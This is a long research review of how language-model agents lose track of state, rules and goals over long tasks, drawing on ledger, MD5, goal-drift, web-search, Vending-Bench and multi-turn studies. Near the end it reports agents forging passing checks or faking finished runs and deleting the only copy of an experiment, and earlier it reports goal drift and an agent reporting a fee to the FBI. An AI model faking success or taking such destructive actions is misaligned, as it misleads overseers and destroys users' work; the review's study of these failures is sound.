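Other results suggest that a mistake can have a weak or even helpful influence on later steps. In GPT-4o's biographies, an error made the next fact only slightly more likely to be wrong. In *When to Intervene?* (2026), agents that had recovered from one error recovered from 76% of later errors of the same type and 48% of later errors of other types. The first recovery may have given them a solution to reuse, though some types of error may also be easier to recover from. These figures don't measure how often agents make new errors. Agents that recovered from every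 error completed 60% of their tasks. Those that recovered from only some completed 18%, about the same as the 21% for those that recovered from none.

None of these 2026 studies varies the share of errors in a model's history and then scores a single new step, as the turn-100 test did. The Qwen3 result suggests that current thinking models self-condition less when doing simple sums, but it doesn't show whether the same is true over a long agent run, where their notes, code and messages remain available to later steps.

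## Which information is lost first, and how does inconsistency appear?

The invoice agent has to keep a running total, a list of suppliers and the 5,000-euro rule. If it loses any of them, it fails the task, but a single pass-or-fail score for the whole folder doesn't show which one it lost. To study this loss of carried information, the last of the four candidate causes, experimenters have to score each kind of information separately at every step.

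### A ledger with three scores

In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, Serval tested Qwen3-8B, with thinking switched off, on ledgers of 400 records. Each record contained a four-character code, two whole numbers and a random string. For each record, the model had to write how many records it had seen so far, the code in capitals, the sum of the two numbers and a copy of the string. If the code had appeared before, it had to report a duplicate and the count instead. The model's own answers stayed in the context, right or wrong. Serval ran 20 ledgers on each of two computers.

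The count was correct at all 8,000 steps on both machines. The hazard for the code and the sum stayed around 0.4% per step, although the data don't rule out that it doubled late in the run. The hazard for duplicates rose from 0.19% per step before step 200 to 1.1% after it.

The model didn't get worse during the run at recognising codes that returned after 5 or 40 records. It missed 7 of 120 before step 200 and 4 of 100 afterwards. Some of the late errors were misses on codes from much further back, which can't occur early in a run. The model missed 20 of 80 codes that returned after 150 records but only 8 of 80 that returned after 300, so distance alone doesn't explain the misses.

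The other late errors were false alarms, in which the model called a new code a duplicate. It made one among 3,860 new codes before step 200 and 39 among 3,740 after it. The invoice agent would make the same error if it mistook a new supplier for one already on its list and never asked for the tax number. False alarms fit the interference described earlier, because the context contains more and more codes that a new one might resemble. However, the number of codes, the context length and the number of steps all rose together, so the experiment can't separate their effects.

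Larger Qwen3 models recognised duplicates better. After step 173, the hazard per step was 1.3% for the 8-billion-parameter model, 0.16% for the 14-billion and 0.05% for the 32-billion. The counter didn't improve as steadily with size. It failed in 2 of 20 runs with the largest model but in none with the two middle sizes.

### How extra text breaks the counter

Serval then put a block of irrelevant text before every record. The counter failed in all 20 runs on each machine, and on one machine 5,072 of the 8,000 lines had a wrong count. Errors in the code and the sum didn't measurably increase. Input length is very unlikely to be the reason the counter failed, because the block raised the median input at step 100 only from about 5,900 to 6,700 tokens, and the counter had still been correct on longer inputs at the end of the ordinary runs.

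Adding a list of the codes seen so far cut duplicate errors by about three-quarters on one machine, but the counter failed in every run, typically by step 18. A list in the same format with codes that never occurred in the ledger broke the counter about as early, so the list's relevance doesn't seem to matter. Repeating the rules before every record led to a duplicate error within 25 records in every run, though Serval tried this in only a few runs.

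The model didn't correct a wrong count on its own. Around step 100, Serval changed the count in one of the model's answers to a number 10 too high. In all 20 runs the model kept counting from the wrong number, just as the invoice agent carried its 630 euros forward. When each later message began with the last correct count, all 20 runs returned to the right number within one or two steps.

A further experiment combined reminders with the irrelevant block, over 200 steps.

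| Added to the irrelevant block | Runs with a counter error | Lines with a wrong count |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 15 of 20 | 37% |
| Neutral text as long as the reminder | 19 of 20 | 43% |
| One reminder, after the first error | 15 of 20 | 21% |
| A reminder before every message | 0 of 20 | 0% |

After a single reminder, the count stayed correct to the end in 4 of the 15 runs that needed one. In another 4 it recovered and later went wrong again, and in 5 it never recovered.

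These reminders came from a program that had the correct count, and a model may not be able to supply its own. *StateWise* (2026) describes a test in which Llama-3.1-8B had to list the rules in force before each answer. Its lists matched the actual rules 0.3% of the time, and it followed the rules less well than when it wrote no list.

Serval's results come from one family of models, compressed to run on ordinary hardware, and from an artificial task. Serval also warns against assuming the counter result holds for values that are harder to carry, such as Sinha and colleagues' running sum.

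### Four numbers through 196 tool calls

Pai and Xian's MD5 task is harder to keep track of. The model, OpenAI's open gpt-oss-120b, works through 64 rounds with three tool calls each, plus four calls to set up and finish. Each round produces one new number, and the model must then reassign the four numbers it carries, a, b, c and d. The old d becomes a, the new number becomes b, the old b becomes c, and the old c becomes d. The tools do the arithmetic, so the model only has to pass on the right numbers in the right order.

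With one provider, Fireworks, 34 sessions produced a fingerprint, and 21 of these (62%) were correct. If all 196 calls were equally reliable, this would imply a step accuracy of 99.75%. Another 71 sessions ended without a fingerprint. Counting them as failures lowers the success rate to 20% and the implied step accuracy to 99.2%, but this is too harsh because some were development runs that Pai and Xian aborted. With the same model on a second provider, Groq, only two sessions produced a fingerprint, and both were wrong.

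The most common new error was putting the four numbers in the wrong positions. In other failed runs, the model left out calls, repeated them or stopped early. MD5's rounds come in four groups of 16. Seven long runs jumped from round 39 to round 48, skipping exactly the second half of the third group, and a couple of runs also skipped the second half of the second group. Serval contrasts this with the ledger, where the model wrote its count on every line and didn't lose its place. But gpt-oss-120b also wrote the round number in its tool calls, so writing a number down doesn't always keep a model from losing its place.

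In a harder version, a second copy of the model did the arithmetic in place of the tools. Correcting all of the second copy's mistakes didn't fix runs in which the first copy had mixed up the four numbers, so keeping track of the numbers was evidently harder than calculating with them.

### When deleting text helps and when it hurts

gpt-oss-120b writes its reasoning in a separate part of the conversation, and some providers' software leaves this out of the next request. When the reasoning was missing, the model usually collapsed within the first 12 to 24 calls. It repeated itself or declared the job finished.

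This seems to conflict with the running-sum results, in which Gemma 3 12B did better with old turns deleted, and Qwen3's thinking models did well without their old reasoning. The effect may depend on what the deleted text contained. In the running sum, the deleted turns held old errors but nothing the model still needed. In the MD5 task, the reasoning may record which number belongs in which position and what comes next, so deleting it would remove information the model still needs.

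This interpretation is based on comparisons between different models on different tasks, and one of Pai and Xian's results doesn't fully fit it. They moved the same reasoning, token for token, into the model's ordinary messages, and the runs still failed. No information was missing from the context, so where the information appeared must have mattered too. Perhaps the model had learned in training to use its working notes only where they normally appear.

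An experiment in *A State-Update Prompting Strategy for Efficient and Robust Multi-Turn Dialogue* (Liu, 2025) gives the interpretation more support. A Qwen2.5 model read a set of paragraphs over five turns, collected the sentences relevant to a question and then answered it. Liu varied whether the model saw the earlier conversation and whether it saw a list of the sentences it had selected so far. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored the results, and higher scores are better.

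| What the model saw from earlier turns | Score for the selected sentences | Score for the answer |
|---|---|---|
| The conversation | 5.21 | 6.33 |
| The conversation and the list | 6.71 | 6.41 |
| Only the list | 6.91 | 7.22 |
| Neither | 3.74 | 4.68 |

Deleting the conversation lowered both scores when there was no list and raised both when there was a list. The old conversation therefore helped only when it was the sole source of the earlier findings.

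### Rules over fifty turns

A model can also stop applying a rule that is still in its context, as the invoice agent did at step 60. Canaverde, Alves and colleagues (2026) measured this in *SEQUOR* with 11 models in simulated 50-turn conversations. They took rules from real chats, such as a ban on pronouns, and counted a turn as correct only if the answer followed every rule in force.

Average accuracy fell by 26% between the first turn and the last when models had one rule from the start, by 38% when they had three rules from the start, and by 63% when they started with one rule and were given two more later. Part of the 63% drop comes from the scoring, because models had one rule to break in the first turn and three in the last. But after the third rule was added, models also did worse than in conversations that had all three rules from the start. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite,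 lost up to 12% with one rule and 40% with added rules.

When a new rule replaced the old one, accuracy returned to about its first-turn level, even at turn 41, so a long conversation evidently doesn't stop a model from following a rule it has just read. Accuracy then fell faster than it had at the beginning.

The software dropped the oldest turns whenever a conversation outgrew a model's window, so some models may no longer have had the original rule. Dropped turns can't explain every decline, because accuracy also fell by 27% in another set of conversations, where rules changed at random and each current rule had appeared within the last 15 turns. The number of rules also varied in that set, though.

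In *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents*, Gamage (2026) concludes that models stop obeying prohibitions as a conversation gets longer but keep following requirements. Gamage had models investigate a simulated computer fault under eight formatting rules and then asked for a detailed report. Mistral Large 3 obeyed a ban on bullet points in 73% of runs when asked for the report at turn 5, 33% at turn 16 and 20% at turn 25, but it included a required incident number every time.

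In these results, compliance varied by rule. At turn 25, Mistral still avoided the word "however" in every run and the first person in 97%, while Qwen 3.5 ended its report with a required marker in only 33% of runs. Mistral's compliance fell most for the bans on bullet points and code blocks, two formats common in technical reports.

Gamage also acknowledges that a model may keep using a required phrase because it can copy it from all its earlier answers. A model that obeys a ban on bullet points has no such example to copy, and any bullet point it does use becomes a bad example. Gemma 4 31B broke a rule in only 2 of 363 trials, so models don't inevitably stop following instructions as the context fills up.

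### Drifting from a goal

Goal drift is an agent's gradual departure from its instructed goal. In *Technical Report*, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) studied it with agents that managed a simulated investment fund. The agent's lasting goal was to minimise emissions, but it was instructed to pursue profit until the fund reached a certain size, then sell its high-emission stocks and return to minimising emissions.

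The longer the agents had pursued profit, the more they drifted. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 steps. Claude 3.5 Sonnet still bought the right stocks after 64 steps and more than 90,000 tokens, though in the hardest version it didn't sell quite all of the wrong ones. Failing to sell was the more common problem for the other agents too.

To find the cause, Arike and colleagues replaced the profit phase with an equally long message of one repeated token. Most agents then drifted much less, so distance from the instructions can't explain most of the drift. When they instead replaced the agent's earlier responses with random strings, drift increased with the number of strings, which suggests that agents continue the pattern of their past behaviour. Arike and colleagues call this evidence only suggestive because most of the correlations weren't statistically significant. An agent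 that copies random strings also can't trade, which their measure counts as maximum drift even though the agent hasn't adopted another goal.

Newer models resist direct pressure much better. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) gave agents a profit goal in the same simulation and sent them messages urging them to protect the environment. GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the other newer models showed almost no drift over 30 steps. But when they took over from GPT-4o mini after it had drifted, several continued in its direction. This resembles self-conditioning, except that the errors came from another model. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini reliably returned to the profit goal.

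In a version where the goal changed after 32 steps, only GPT-5.1 recovered fully within ten steps of taking over. The others usually invested new money correctly but kept the old stocks. Some of this apparent drift may come from unclear instructions, since GPT-5-mini kept to the goal consistently in the takeover test only when explicitly told that the budget included stocks it already held. Most agents recovered from an inherited history in a simulated emergency room, where they only had to sort a queue of patients.

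### Contradictions in long stories

A model writing a long text also has to stay consistent with its own earlier statements. In *Lost in Stories*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) asked models for stories of 8,000 to 10,000 words and used OpenAI's o4-mini to look for contradictions. In one story, a patient is named Michael Johnson in a hospital file but Robert Wilson on his identity card. The most common mistakes were about facts and the order of events.

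GPT-5 made 0.113 detected errors per 10,000 words, or about one error in every 11 stories. The rates were 0.305 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.520 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The number of errors in a story grew roughly in proportion to its length, as it would if every word were equally likely to introduce an error. This is a little surprising, because each new sentence could contradict more earlier statements.

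*ConWriter* (2026) reports that some models had a lower error rate in stories of length 12K than in those of length 3K, though a few detected errors can give a low rate when divided by the length of a longer text. The checking model may also miss contradictions between distant passages, which would hide a rise in the true rate.

### Evidence that drift levels off

Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *Drift No More?*, dispute the idea that models depart further and further from their instructions. They compared three open models with GPT-4.1, which served as the reference for good behaviour. At each turn they calculated the divergence, D, a measure of how much two models' probabilities for the next token differ. It is zero if the probabilities are identical. They then fitted a line to the change in divergence from one turn to the next:

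change in D = a + b × D

If b is negative, a high divergence tends to fall and a low one to rise. No change is expected at −a/b, which is 20.4 for Llama 3.1 8B (a = 29.2, b = −1.43). All the fitted slopes were negative, and Dongre and colleagues conclude that something pulls the models back towards a stable level.

A negative slope can also occur without such a pull. If D varied at random around a fixed average, an unusually high value would usually be followed by a lower one, and b would be −1. Three of the six fitted slopes are within 0.05 of −1. Under either explanation, the slopes are evidence against rapid accumulation, but conversations of eight to ten turns are too short to reveal a slow decline like the one Canaverde and colleagues found over 50 turns. The divergence also reflects differences in wording, so it could stay level while a model broke more rules.

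Dongre and colleagues also tested reminders of the goal. In simulated customer-service conversations, reminders at turns 4 and 7 lowered the average divergence by 6% to 12%. In a rewriting task with increasingly conflicting instructions, reminders lowered the estimated level of divergence for Llama 3.1 8B from 20.4 to 17.6 but raised it for the 70B version from 14.8 to 15.7.

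## How do agents fail in long real tasks, and does it happen only near the limit?

Most of the experiments so far used tasks simple enough to score at every step, such as running sums and ledgers. An agent that searches the web or repairs a program can reach the right result in many ways, so researchers have to work out what went wrong, and when, from the record of the run. These results are less exact, but they cover failures that can't occur in a ledger task, such as stopping a search too early.

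### Giving up with room to spare

In *Diagnosing and Mitigating Context Rot in Long-horizon Search*, Xia, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied agents that answer difficult questions by searching and reading documents. They used four open models: GLM-4.7, GLM-5.0 and MiniMax-M2.5, with context windows of about 200,000 tokens, and Qwen3.5, with 256,000. They left out closed models, whose reasoning is usually hidden. The questions came from BrowseComp and xbench-DeepSearch, which require searching the live web, and BrowseComp-Plus, which uses a fixed set of documents. Each run could last up to 100 turns.

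Another model sorted the runs by how they ended. In each run, the agent answered confidently, answered while admitting that it hadn't confirmed everything, gave up, or ran out of context or turns before answering. On 300 runs that people had also sorted, the model's labels matched theirs 98.7% of the time.

In short runs, wrong answers were mostly confident. As runs got longer, accuracy fell sharply, and the agents increasingly gave up or gave a wrong answer with stated doubt. The totals for BrowseComp, in percent of runs, were:

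| Model | Right | Wrong, confident | Wrong, with doubt | Gave up | Ran out of context or turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.0 | 44.6 | 10.6 | 26.2 | 18.6 | 0 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 36.0 | 10.6 | 48.2 | 5.2 | 0 |
| Qwen3.5 | 35.0 | 11.6 | 33.6 | 19.8 | 0 |
| GLM-4.7 | 33.8 | 8.0 | 19.6 | 38.6 | 0 |

The last column gives the most direct evidence on whether agents fail only near the limit. No BrowseComp run ended because the agent ran out of context or turns. GLM-4.7 averaged 28 tool calls per question and Qwen3.5 averaged 22, so most runs could have continued for much longer.

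The results differed on the other two collections. On xbench-DeepSearch, all four models gave confident wrong answers more often than they gave up or expressed doubt about a wrong answer. On BrowseComp-Plus, answers with stated doubt were right more often than wrong. An agent's stated doubt is therefore a useful warning in some tasks but not a reliable sign of failure.

One of the doubtful answers was to a question asking who was governor in 2005 of the state with the lowest population density in its country. The question added that the state shares its official bird with another state and has a border of over 800 kilometres with a neighbour. The state was in India, but the agent assumed that the country was the United States. It considered Alaska, Wyoming and Montana, and named the governor of Alaska, although it noted that Alaska borders no other US state and suggested that the question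 might contain errors. More searching would hardly have helped while the agent kept that assumption.

### Long runs or hard questions?

Hard questions take longer to research, and agents get them wrong more often. So accuracy would be lower on longer runs even if the length itself caused no errors.

Xia and colleagues address this by grouping questions by difficulty. They ran each question five times and called it easy for a model that succeeded in at least 80% of its runs. Even on easy questions, models that failed often gave up or gave a doubtful wrong answer, particularly on BrowseComp and BrowseComp-Plus. Since the model had answered the same question correctly in other runs, it probably stopped too soon.

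This shows that agents give up on questions they can solve, but not that length makes them do so. The groups mix short and long runs, and testing the effect of length requires comparing runs of different lengths on the same question. Five runs also give only a rough measure of difficulty. If a model has an even chance of solving a question, there is a 19% chance that it will succeed in at least four of the five runs and the question will count as easy.

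Xia and colleagues also had a model label steps as struggling when the agent's reasoning described repeated failure or a lack of progress. Among runs of similar length, those with a larger share of struggling steps more often ended in giving up or a doubtful wrong answer. Longer runs also ended this way more often than shorter runs with a similar share of struggling steps. They infer that agents become more likely to stop as failed searches build up in the context.

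That is plausible, but the comparison doesn't separate the effect of failed searches from that of length. If half the steps are struggles, a run of 60 steps contains 30 struggles and a run of 20 contains 10, so the longer run has more traces of failure as well as more tokens. The two measures also overlap, because a step counts as a struggle if the agent writes that it still can't find the answer, which is what an agent writes when it is about to give up.

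Telling the agents to keep searching barely helped. With up to two such prompts per run, the share of GLM-4.7's BrowseComp runs that ended in giving up or a doubtful wrong answer fell from 58.2% to 57.8%, a difference of about two runs in 500. Qwen3.5's share fell from 53.4% to 53.0%. The prompts may have failed because the unsuccessful searches were still in the context, but the agents may also have had no better searches to try.

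The best evidence that difficulty isn't the whole explanation comes from running the same questions with less history. When the software deleted old search results each time the context reached 64,000 tokens, the share of Qwen3.5's BrowseComp runs that ended inconclusively fell from 53.4% to 41.2%. With a 32,000-token threshold, it fell to 19.4%. Accuracy rose less, from 35.0% to 44.6% at the lower threshold, partly because 17% of runs now ended without any answer. Deleting the results removed both tokens and traces of failure, so it is unclear which of them had made the agents stop.

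### A vending machine and a full memory

*Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) examines whether agents break down when their context fills up. The agents run a simulated vending machine business. Each agent starts with $500, pays a $2 daily fee, and has to find suppliers, order stock, set prices and collect the earnings. Each task is simple, but a run can last 2,000 messages, and most runs use around 25 million tokens in total. The model sees only the latest 30,000 tokens of its history, though it can save notes in a scratchpad and two databases.

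All the models had runs that went badly wrong, usually after a small misunderstanding. A supplier's email gave an expected delivery date, and on the morning of that day the agent assumed that the goods had already arrived. They were due later in the day, so its attempt to fill the machine failed. A person could have waited or checked again, but the agents looked for a bigger problem. In its shortest run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet declared the business closed and reported the continuing $2 fee to the FBI as a cybercrime. In its worst run, o3-mini described its tool calls in words instead of making them for about 1,300 messages.

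Backlund and Petersson compared the day each model stopped selling anything with the day its 30,000-token memory filled up, averaging over five runs.

| Model | Day sales stopped | Day memory filled |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 102 | 51 |
| o3-mini | 86 | 52 |
| GPT-4o mini | 71 | 57 |
| GPT-4o | 65 | 50 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 50 | 47 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 35 | 33 |
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | 25 | 111 |
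| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 15 | 9 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 8 | 32 |

The correlation between the two columns is only 0.17, which Backlund and Petersson take as evidence that growing input length can't be the only cause of the breakdowns. But the correlation rises to 0.81 when one model, Gemini 2.0 Pro, is excluded. Even that wouldn't show that a full memory causes breakdowns, because both columns count simulated days. A model that writes little each day fills its memory later and also gets through more days before the run ends.

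The models in the same experiment could accept between 100,000 and 2 million tokens, so none of them broke down near its real limit. On average, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's sales stopped 51 days after its context had stopped growing, so growth can't have been the immediate trigger. GPT-4o mini also did worse with a memory of 60,000 tokens than with one of 10,000, although results varied a lot between runs.

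The paper's abstract goes further and suggests that memory limits don't cause the breakdowns, but the comparison of dates doesn't support this. Once the memory is full, each new message pushes out an old one, so an agent that fails weeks later may have lost something it needed. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote long daily summaries in its scratchpad but never read them again.

### Returning to an earlier task

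Chung, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Long-Context Reasoning in LLM-Based WebAgents*, tested whether an agent could resume an earlier task after a long interruption. They split each of 56 web tasks into two parts, the second relying on the first. For example, the first part might be to find hotels near an airport, and the second to find restaurants near "that airport". Between the parts, they inserted records of unrelated web tasks until the history reached a chosen length between 25,000 and 150,000 tokens.

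Without the unrelated records, o4-mini completed 46.2% of the tasks and GPT-4.1 completed 44.4%. With 150,000 tokens of history, they completed 21.2% and 2.7%. The abstract gives the overall fall as from 40–50% to less than 10%, but o4-mini's success rate stayed above 20%. GPT-4.1 can take in about a million tokens, so it failed almost all the tasks with roughly 15% of its window in use.

Across all lengths, agents never got back to the right website in 72% of GPT-4.1's runs and 48% of Claude 3.7's. In most of these runs, the agent continued the latest unrelated task, such as looking for restaurants on Yelp when it should have been looking for a map of an amusement park. Agents also repeated an action that didn't work until they ran out of steps, even though they were instructed to watch for loops. The mix of failures showed no clear trend with length.

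The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of length. When Chung and colleagues added unrelated records, they also started the agent on the last page of the last unrelated task, so it had to find its way back to a site it would otherwise not have left. The records were also in the same format as the one the agent needed, and similar material competes for attention more than ordinary text does. *Beyond the Leaderboard*, a 2026 review of agent failures, notes that the information the agents needed was still in the context, and argues that managing the context now matters more than lengthening it. The results fit that view, but all four models date from early 2025 or before.

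### Lengthening tasks that agents can do

In *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026) lengthened short tasks by inserting steps that an agent can't skip or by joining several tasks into one. Their test suite, HORIZON, covers websites, operating systems, databases and robot arms. They collected more than 3,100 runs with GPT-5 and Claude 4 models.

As tasks were lengthened, success usually held steady at first and then dropped sharply. Web agents failed after very small extensions, while agents working with operating systems and databases tolerated longer ones. This pattern suggests that reliability per subtask got worse, because if every subtask were equally reliable and errors were independent, the success rate would fall fastest at the beginning. Length could be the cause, but combining tasks also creates extra work, such as checking that a robot hasn't knocked over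 one object while moving another.

The robot tasks show that agents can fail on longer tasks with hardly anything in their context. The model received a list of possible actions and the positions of three cubes, and wrote the whole plan at once. The simulator then carried it out. No tool results piled up, yet success rates fell steeply as the tasks got longer:

| Task length | GPT-5 models | Claude 4 |
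|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 92.6% | 96.3% |
| Second | 40.7% | 25.9% |
| Third | 25.9% | 11.1% |
| Longest | 7.4% | 3.7% |

If subtasks succeeded independently at 92.6%, the overall success rate would fall to 7.4% only after about 34 of them. Wang and colleagues describe the extensions in this domain as minimal, so ordinary compounding can't explain the drop. Unlike most agents, the model also couldn't see a failed grasp and try again.

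In a run on a shopping site, the agent had to report the total of a cancelled order. It found the total, $365.42, but wrote that it would report it after visiting the video games page. It then went back and forth between the pages until it reached the limit of 60 steps and failed the task.

A model sorted the failures into seven types. Planning errors, misunderstood instructions, problems with the environment and accumulated errors made up 72.5%. The other 27.5% were false assumptions, information that had dropped out of the context, and constraints that the agent ignored although they were still in the context. The invoice agent made the last type of error when it added the 7,200-euro invoice at step 60. Wang and colleagues found that the model's labels agreed well with a person's, but they checked only 40 runs.

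### After the first mistake

Final success rates don't show how a run went wrong, so Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, collected 2,518 runs and had people mark the first mistake in each. Of these, 1,851 involved work in a computer terminal (which they call "computer use"), 565 involved repairing software, and 102 involved analysing biological data. Runs averaged about 30 steps in the first two groups and 10 in the third.

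A step counted as a mistake only if it was wrong given what the agent knew at the time and led away from any path that could still solve the task. Of the 1,122 runs with an identifiable first mistake, 30.5% still solved the task. In 38.5%, the agent never noticed the mistake. The recovery rate would be higher if harmless slips were counted. The figures also exclude the 43% of failed runs in which the failure built up gradually and the annotators found no single first mistake.

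When agents noticed a mistake, it was usually because of an error message. They caught the mistake without one in only about one run in seven. Most failed runs also ended without an obvious sign of trouble: in about 84% of failed software and terminal runs, the last step looked correct on its own.

Rahman and colleagues then had models sort 6,967 mistakes from the software and terminal runs into types. Faulty actions, such as invalid or repeated commands, made up 45% of them, but most of these followed from an earlier mistake. Reasoning and planning errors made up 35% of all mistakes and 46% of first mistakes. For example, an agent that wrongly treats a program as installed may issue a series of commands that fail.

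Only 1.2% of the mistakes were memory faults, such as losing earlier information or no longer applying a rule. This seems to conflict with the HORIZON results, in which memory problems are one of the main concerns. The two studies use different categories and tasks, and runs of about 30 steps may be too short for an agent to forget much. Neither result suggests that agents usually fail by forgetting.

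### Does one wrong step cause the next?

In software repair, agents got the next step wrong 3.0% of the time after a correct step and 40.4% of the time after a wrong one. In terminal work, the rates were 5.3% and 58.1%. An error was therefore 11 to 14 times as likely after a wrong step as after a correct one, and Rahman and colleagues conclude that errors spread through a run.

But this ratio shows only a correlation, because nobody introduced the errors deliberately. Suppose that nine runs in ten have a 1% chance of error at each step, while one in ten is on a task beyond the agent's ability and has a 40% chance. Suppose also that no error affects later steps. A step would still be wrong 33% of the time after a wrong step, compared with 3.5% after a correct one, because most wrong steps would come from the difficult runs. Differences between tasks alone could produce a ratio of more than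 nine.

Counting wrong steps can also overstate how many separate mistakes an agent makes. An agent that repeats a rejected command five times may make five wrong steps because of one misunderstanding. Sinha and colleagues' running-sum experiment avoids both problems, so it is much better evidence for self-conditioning.

Rahman and colleagues have more direct evidence that mistakes lead to further mistakes. Models given the full runs labeled 42% of the mistakes in the first third of a run as results of earlier ones, and 61% in the last third. Judging causes from a written record is difficult, though, and two models agreed only moderately on which mistakes were new. Even if the labels are right, many of these later mistakes could come from sensible reasoning about a false premise, like Gemini's search for the Tea.

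### Why feedback matters

Agents repairing software failed to notice their first mistake in 76% of cases but still solved the task 72% of the time. Agents working in a terminal usually noticed their first mistake but solved the task only 19% of the time. Within each group, agents that noticed the mistake solved the task at most two percentage points more often than those that didn't.

Rahman and colleagues attribute this to feedback from the environment. In software repair, a failing test shows that something is wrong, and a passing test confirms that a change has fixed it, so the agent can correct an error without working out where it went wrong. In terminal work, the agent may know it has a problem but have no comparable way to check a solution.

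This explanation makes sense, but Rahman and colleagues didn't test it by varying the feedback. They describe their findings on recovery and on differences between fields as only directional. The two groups also had different tasks, and it may be harder to recover from errors in terminal tasks. A direct experiment would compare agents on the same software tasks with and without access to the tests.

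The invoice agent gets hardly any feedback of this kind. No program rejects the wrong total after invoice 12. A supplier statement showing the amount owed would expose the error, even if the agent never reread its own work.

Feedback after a run could also help, but models are poor at finding where a run went wrong. When Rahman and colleagues asked six leading models to locate the first mistake in failed runs, the best was exactly right 27% of the time in software repair and 32% in terminal work. They then trained a small model, Scout, on the human labels and used it to choose among several attempts at the same task, which doesn't make agents less likely to err within an attempt. With Scout choosing, the success rate on Terminal-Bench 2.0 was 90.2%, compared with 81.8% for single attempts by Claude Opus 4.6. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of software repairs, the rates were 78.0% and 75.6%.

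### Invented successes and late deletions

Some agents reported results they had not achieved, by writing placeholder solutions, simulating a finished run or forging a passing check. Rahman and colleagues saw this most often in open-ended, science-style tasks that had no automatic check to expose it. These are fabrications like the invoice agent's invented invoice, but they concern the agent's own work, and someone who reads only the final report would think the task was done.

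Rahman and colleagues also found 65 unsafe actions, three-quarters of them irreversible. In one run, an agent that had run out of disk space deleted the largest folder it could find, which held the only copy of a long experiment. The benchmark still scored the task as solved. Such cases were rare among successful runs. Between 3 and 14 runs scored as solved included an irreversible, destructive action, depending on which model judged them.

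Rahman and colleagues report that many of the unsafe actions came late in long runs, when the context was filling up and agents cleared files or freed other resources to keep going. This suggests that behaviour may change as the limit approaches, but they don't compare how often such actions occurred at different levels of context use. Deleting files frees disk space, not room in the context, so the effects of low disk space and a full context need separate tests.

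An agent might also cut its work short because it believes little context is left, whether or not this is true. An experimenter could test this by continuing a run several times from the same point, changing only what the agent is told about the remaining tokens. None of these five studies ran this test. The agents that gave up on BrowseComp hadn't run out of context, but a mistaken belief that they were about to could still have influenced some of them.

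## Does consolidating or summarising the context help?

The agents gave up on BrowseComp questions less often when the software deleted their old search results, but deletion can also remove something an agent needs. A more careful approach is to replace the scattered history with one short, current statement of everything the next step requires. The user's request is the easiest thing to consolidate this way, and experiments on conversations have measured how much this helps.

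### The same request, whole or in pieces

Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, split each of 600 requests from existing tests into pieces. One was a school problem about Jay, who makes 20 snowballs an hour, loses 2 every 15 minutes to melting, and needs 60. In the split version, the user first asks only how long Jay needs to get ready, then supplies the rate, the target and the melting in later messages. GPT-4o-mini played the user and revealed at most one piece per turn. The other tasks were writing Python functions, database queries and software commands, captioning tables, and summarising documents.

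All 15 models did worse on every task when the request came in pieces, by 39% on average. GPT-4.1, for example, got 93% of the database queries right from the complete request and 46% from the pieces. This happened even though the scoring favoured the conversations, because a model could attempt an answer after every message and the conversation ended as soon as it got one right. When the models received all the pieces as a list in a single message, they kept 95% of their original score, so the rewording doesn't explain the drop.

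Laban and colleagues ran each request ten times and split the loss into two parts. Ability, a model's 90th-percentile score across the ten runs, fell by 16%. Variability, the gap between its 90th and 10th percentiles, rose by 112%. They conclude that models mostly become unreliable and lose little ability. But for tasks scored pass or fail, the measure almost guarantees this result. A model that solves a problem in six runs out of ten gets the maximum score of 100 for both ability and variability, so a fall from ten successes to six counts entirely as variability.

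In the conversations, the models tended to answer before they had all the information. They filled the gaps with assumptions, then built on those answers when the real requirements arrived. The thinking models, OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek-R1, lost about as much as the others, and their replies were a third longer, which left more room for assumptions. Thinking had protected Qwen3 from its earlier mistakes in the running-sum task, but there every message contained all the information needed for that turn.

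### Repeating the request and starting afresh

Laban and colleagues then tried two ways of restating the request on four of the tasks. In one, the user repeated all the pieces in a final message. In the other, every message repeated all the earlier pieces and added a new one.

| How the model received the request | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Complete, in its original wording | 86.8 | 93.0 |
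| All pieces in one list, with no earlier conversation | 84.4 | 90.9 |
| One piece per message | 50.4 | 59.1 |
| One piece per message, then all of them again at the end | 66.5 | 76.6 |
| Every message repeats all earlier pieces | 61.8 | 65.3 |

Restating everything at the end recovered about half of the loss (44% for GPT-4o-mini and 52% for GPT-4o). Repeating it in every message recovered 31% and 18%, respectively. The final restatement also gave the models one more attempt, which accounts for an unknown part of the gain. It is also hard to automate, because nobody knows in advance which message will be the last.

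The second and fourth rows matter most for agents. In both, the model has just read the complete list of requirements, but in the fourth row the old conversation is still in the context, and the scores are 18 and 14 points lower. A consolidated statement therefore seems to work much better when it replaces the history than when it is added to it. Du and colleagues use the same kind of replacement when they have the model recite the evidence and then solve the problem in a new, short input.

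Newer models still lose accuracy when requests come in pieces. According to The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy*, Laban's team repeated the test on models from GPT-5 onward and found drops of up to 33%, with the most improvement in Python tasks. *What if LLMs Ate Their Words* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) ran the test on five models and found losses of 14 points for GPT-5.6 Luna, 16 for Grok 4.5 and 19 to 22 for three older or smaller models. *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* (2026) makes the task harder by having users change their minds, and reports relative losses of up to about 30%.

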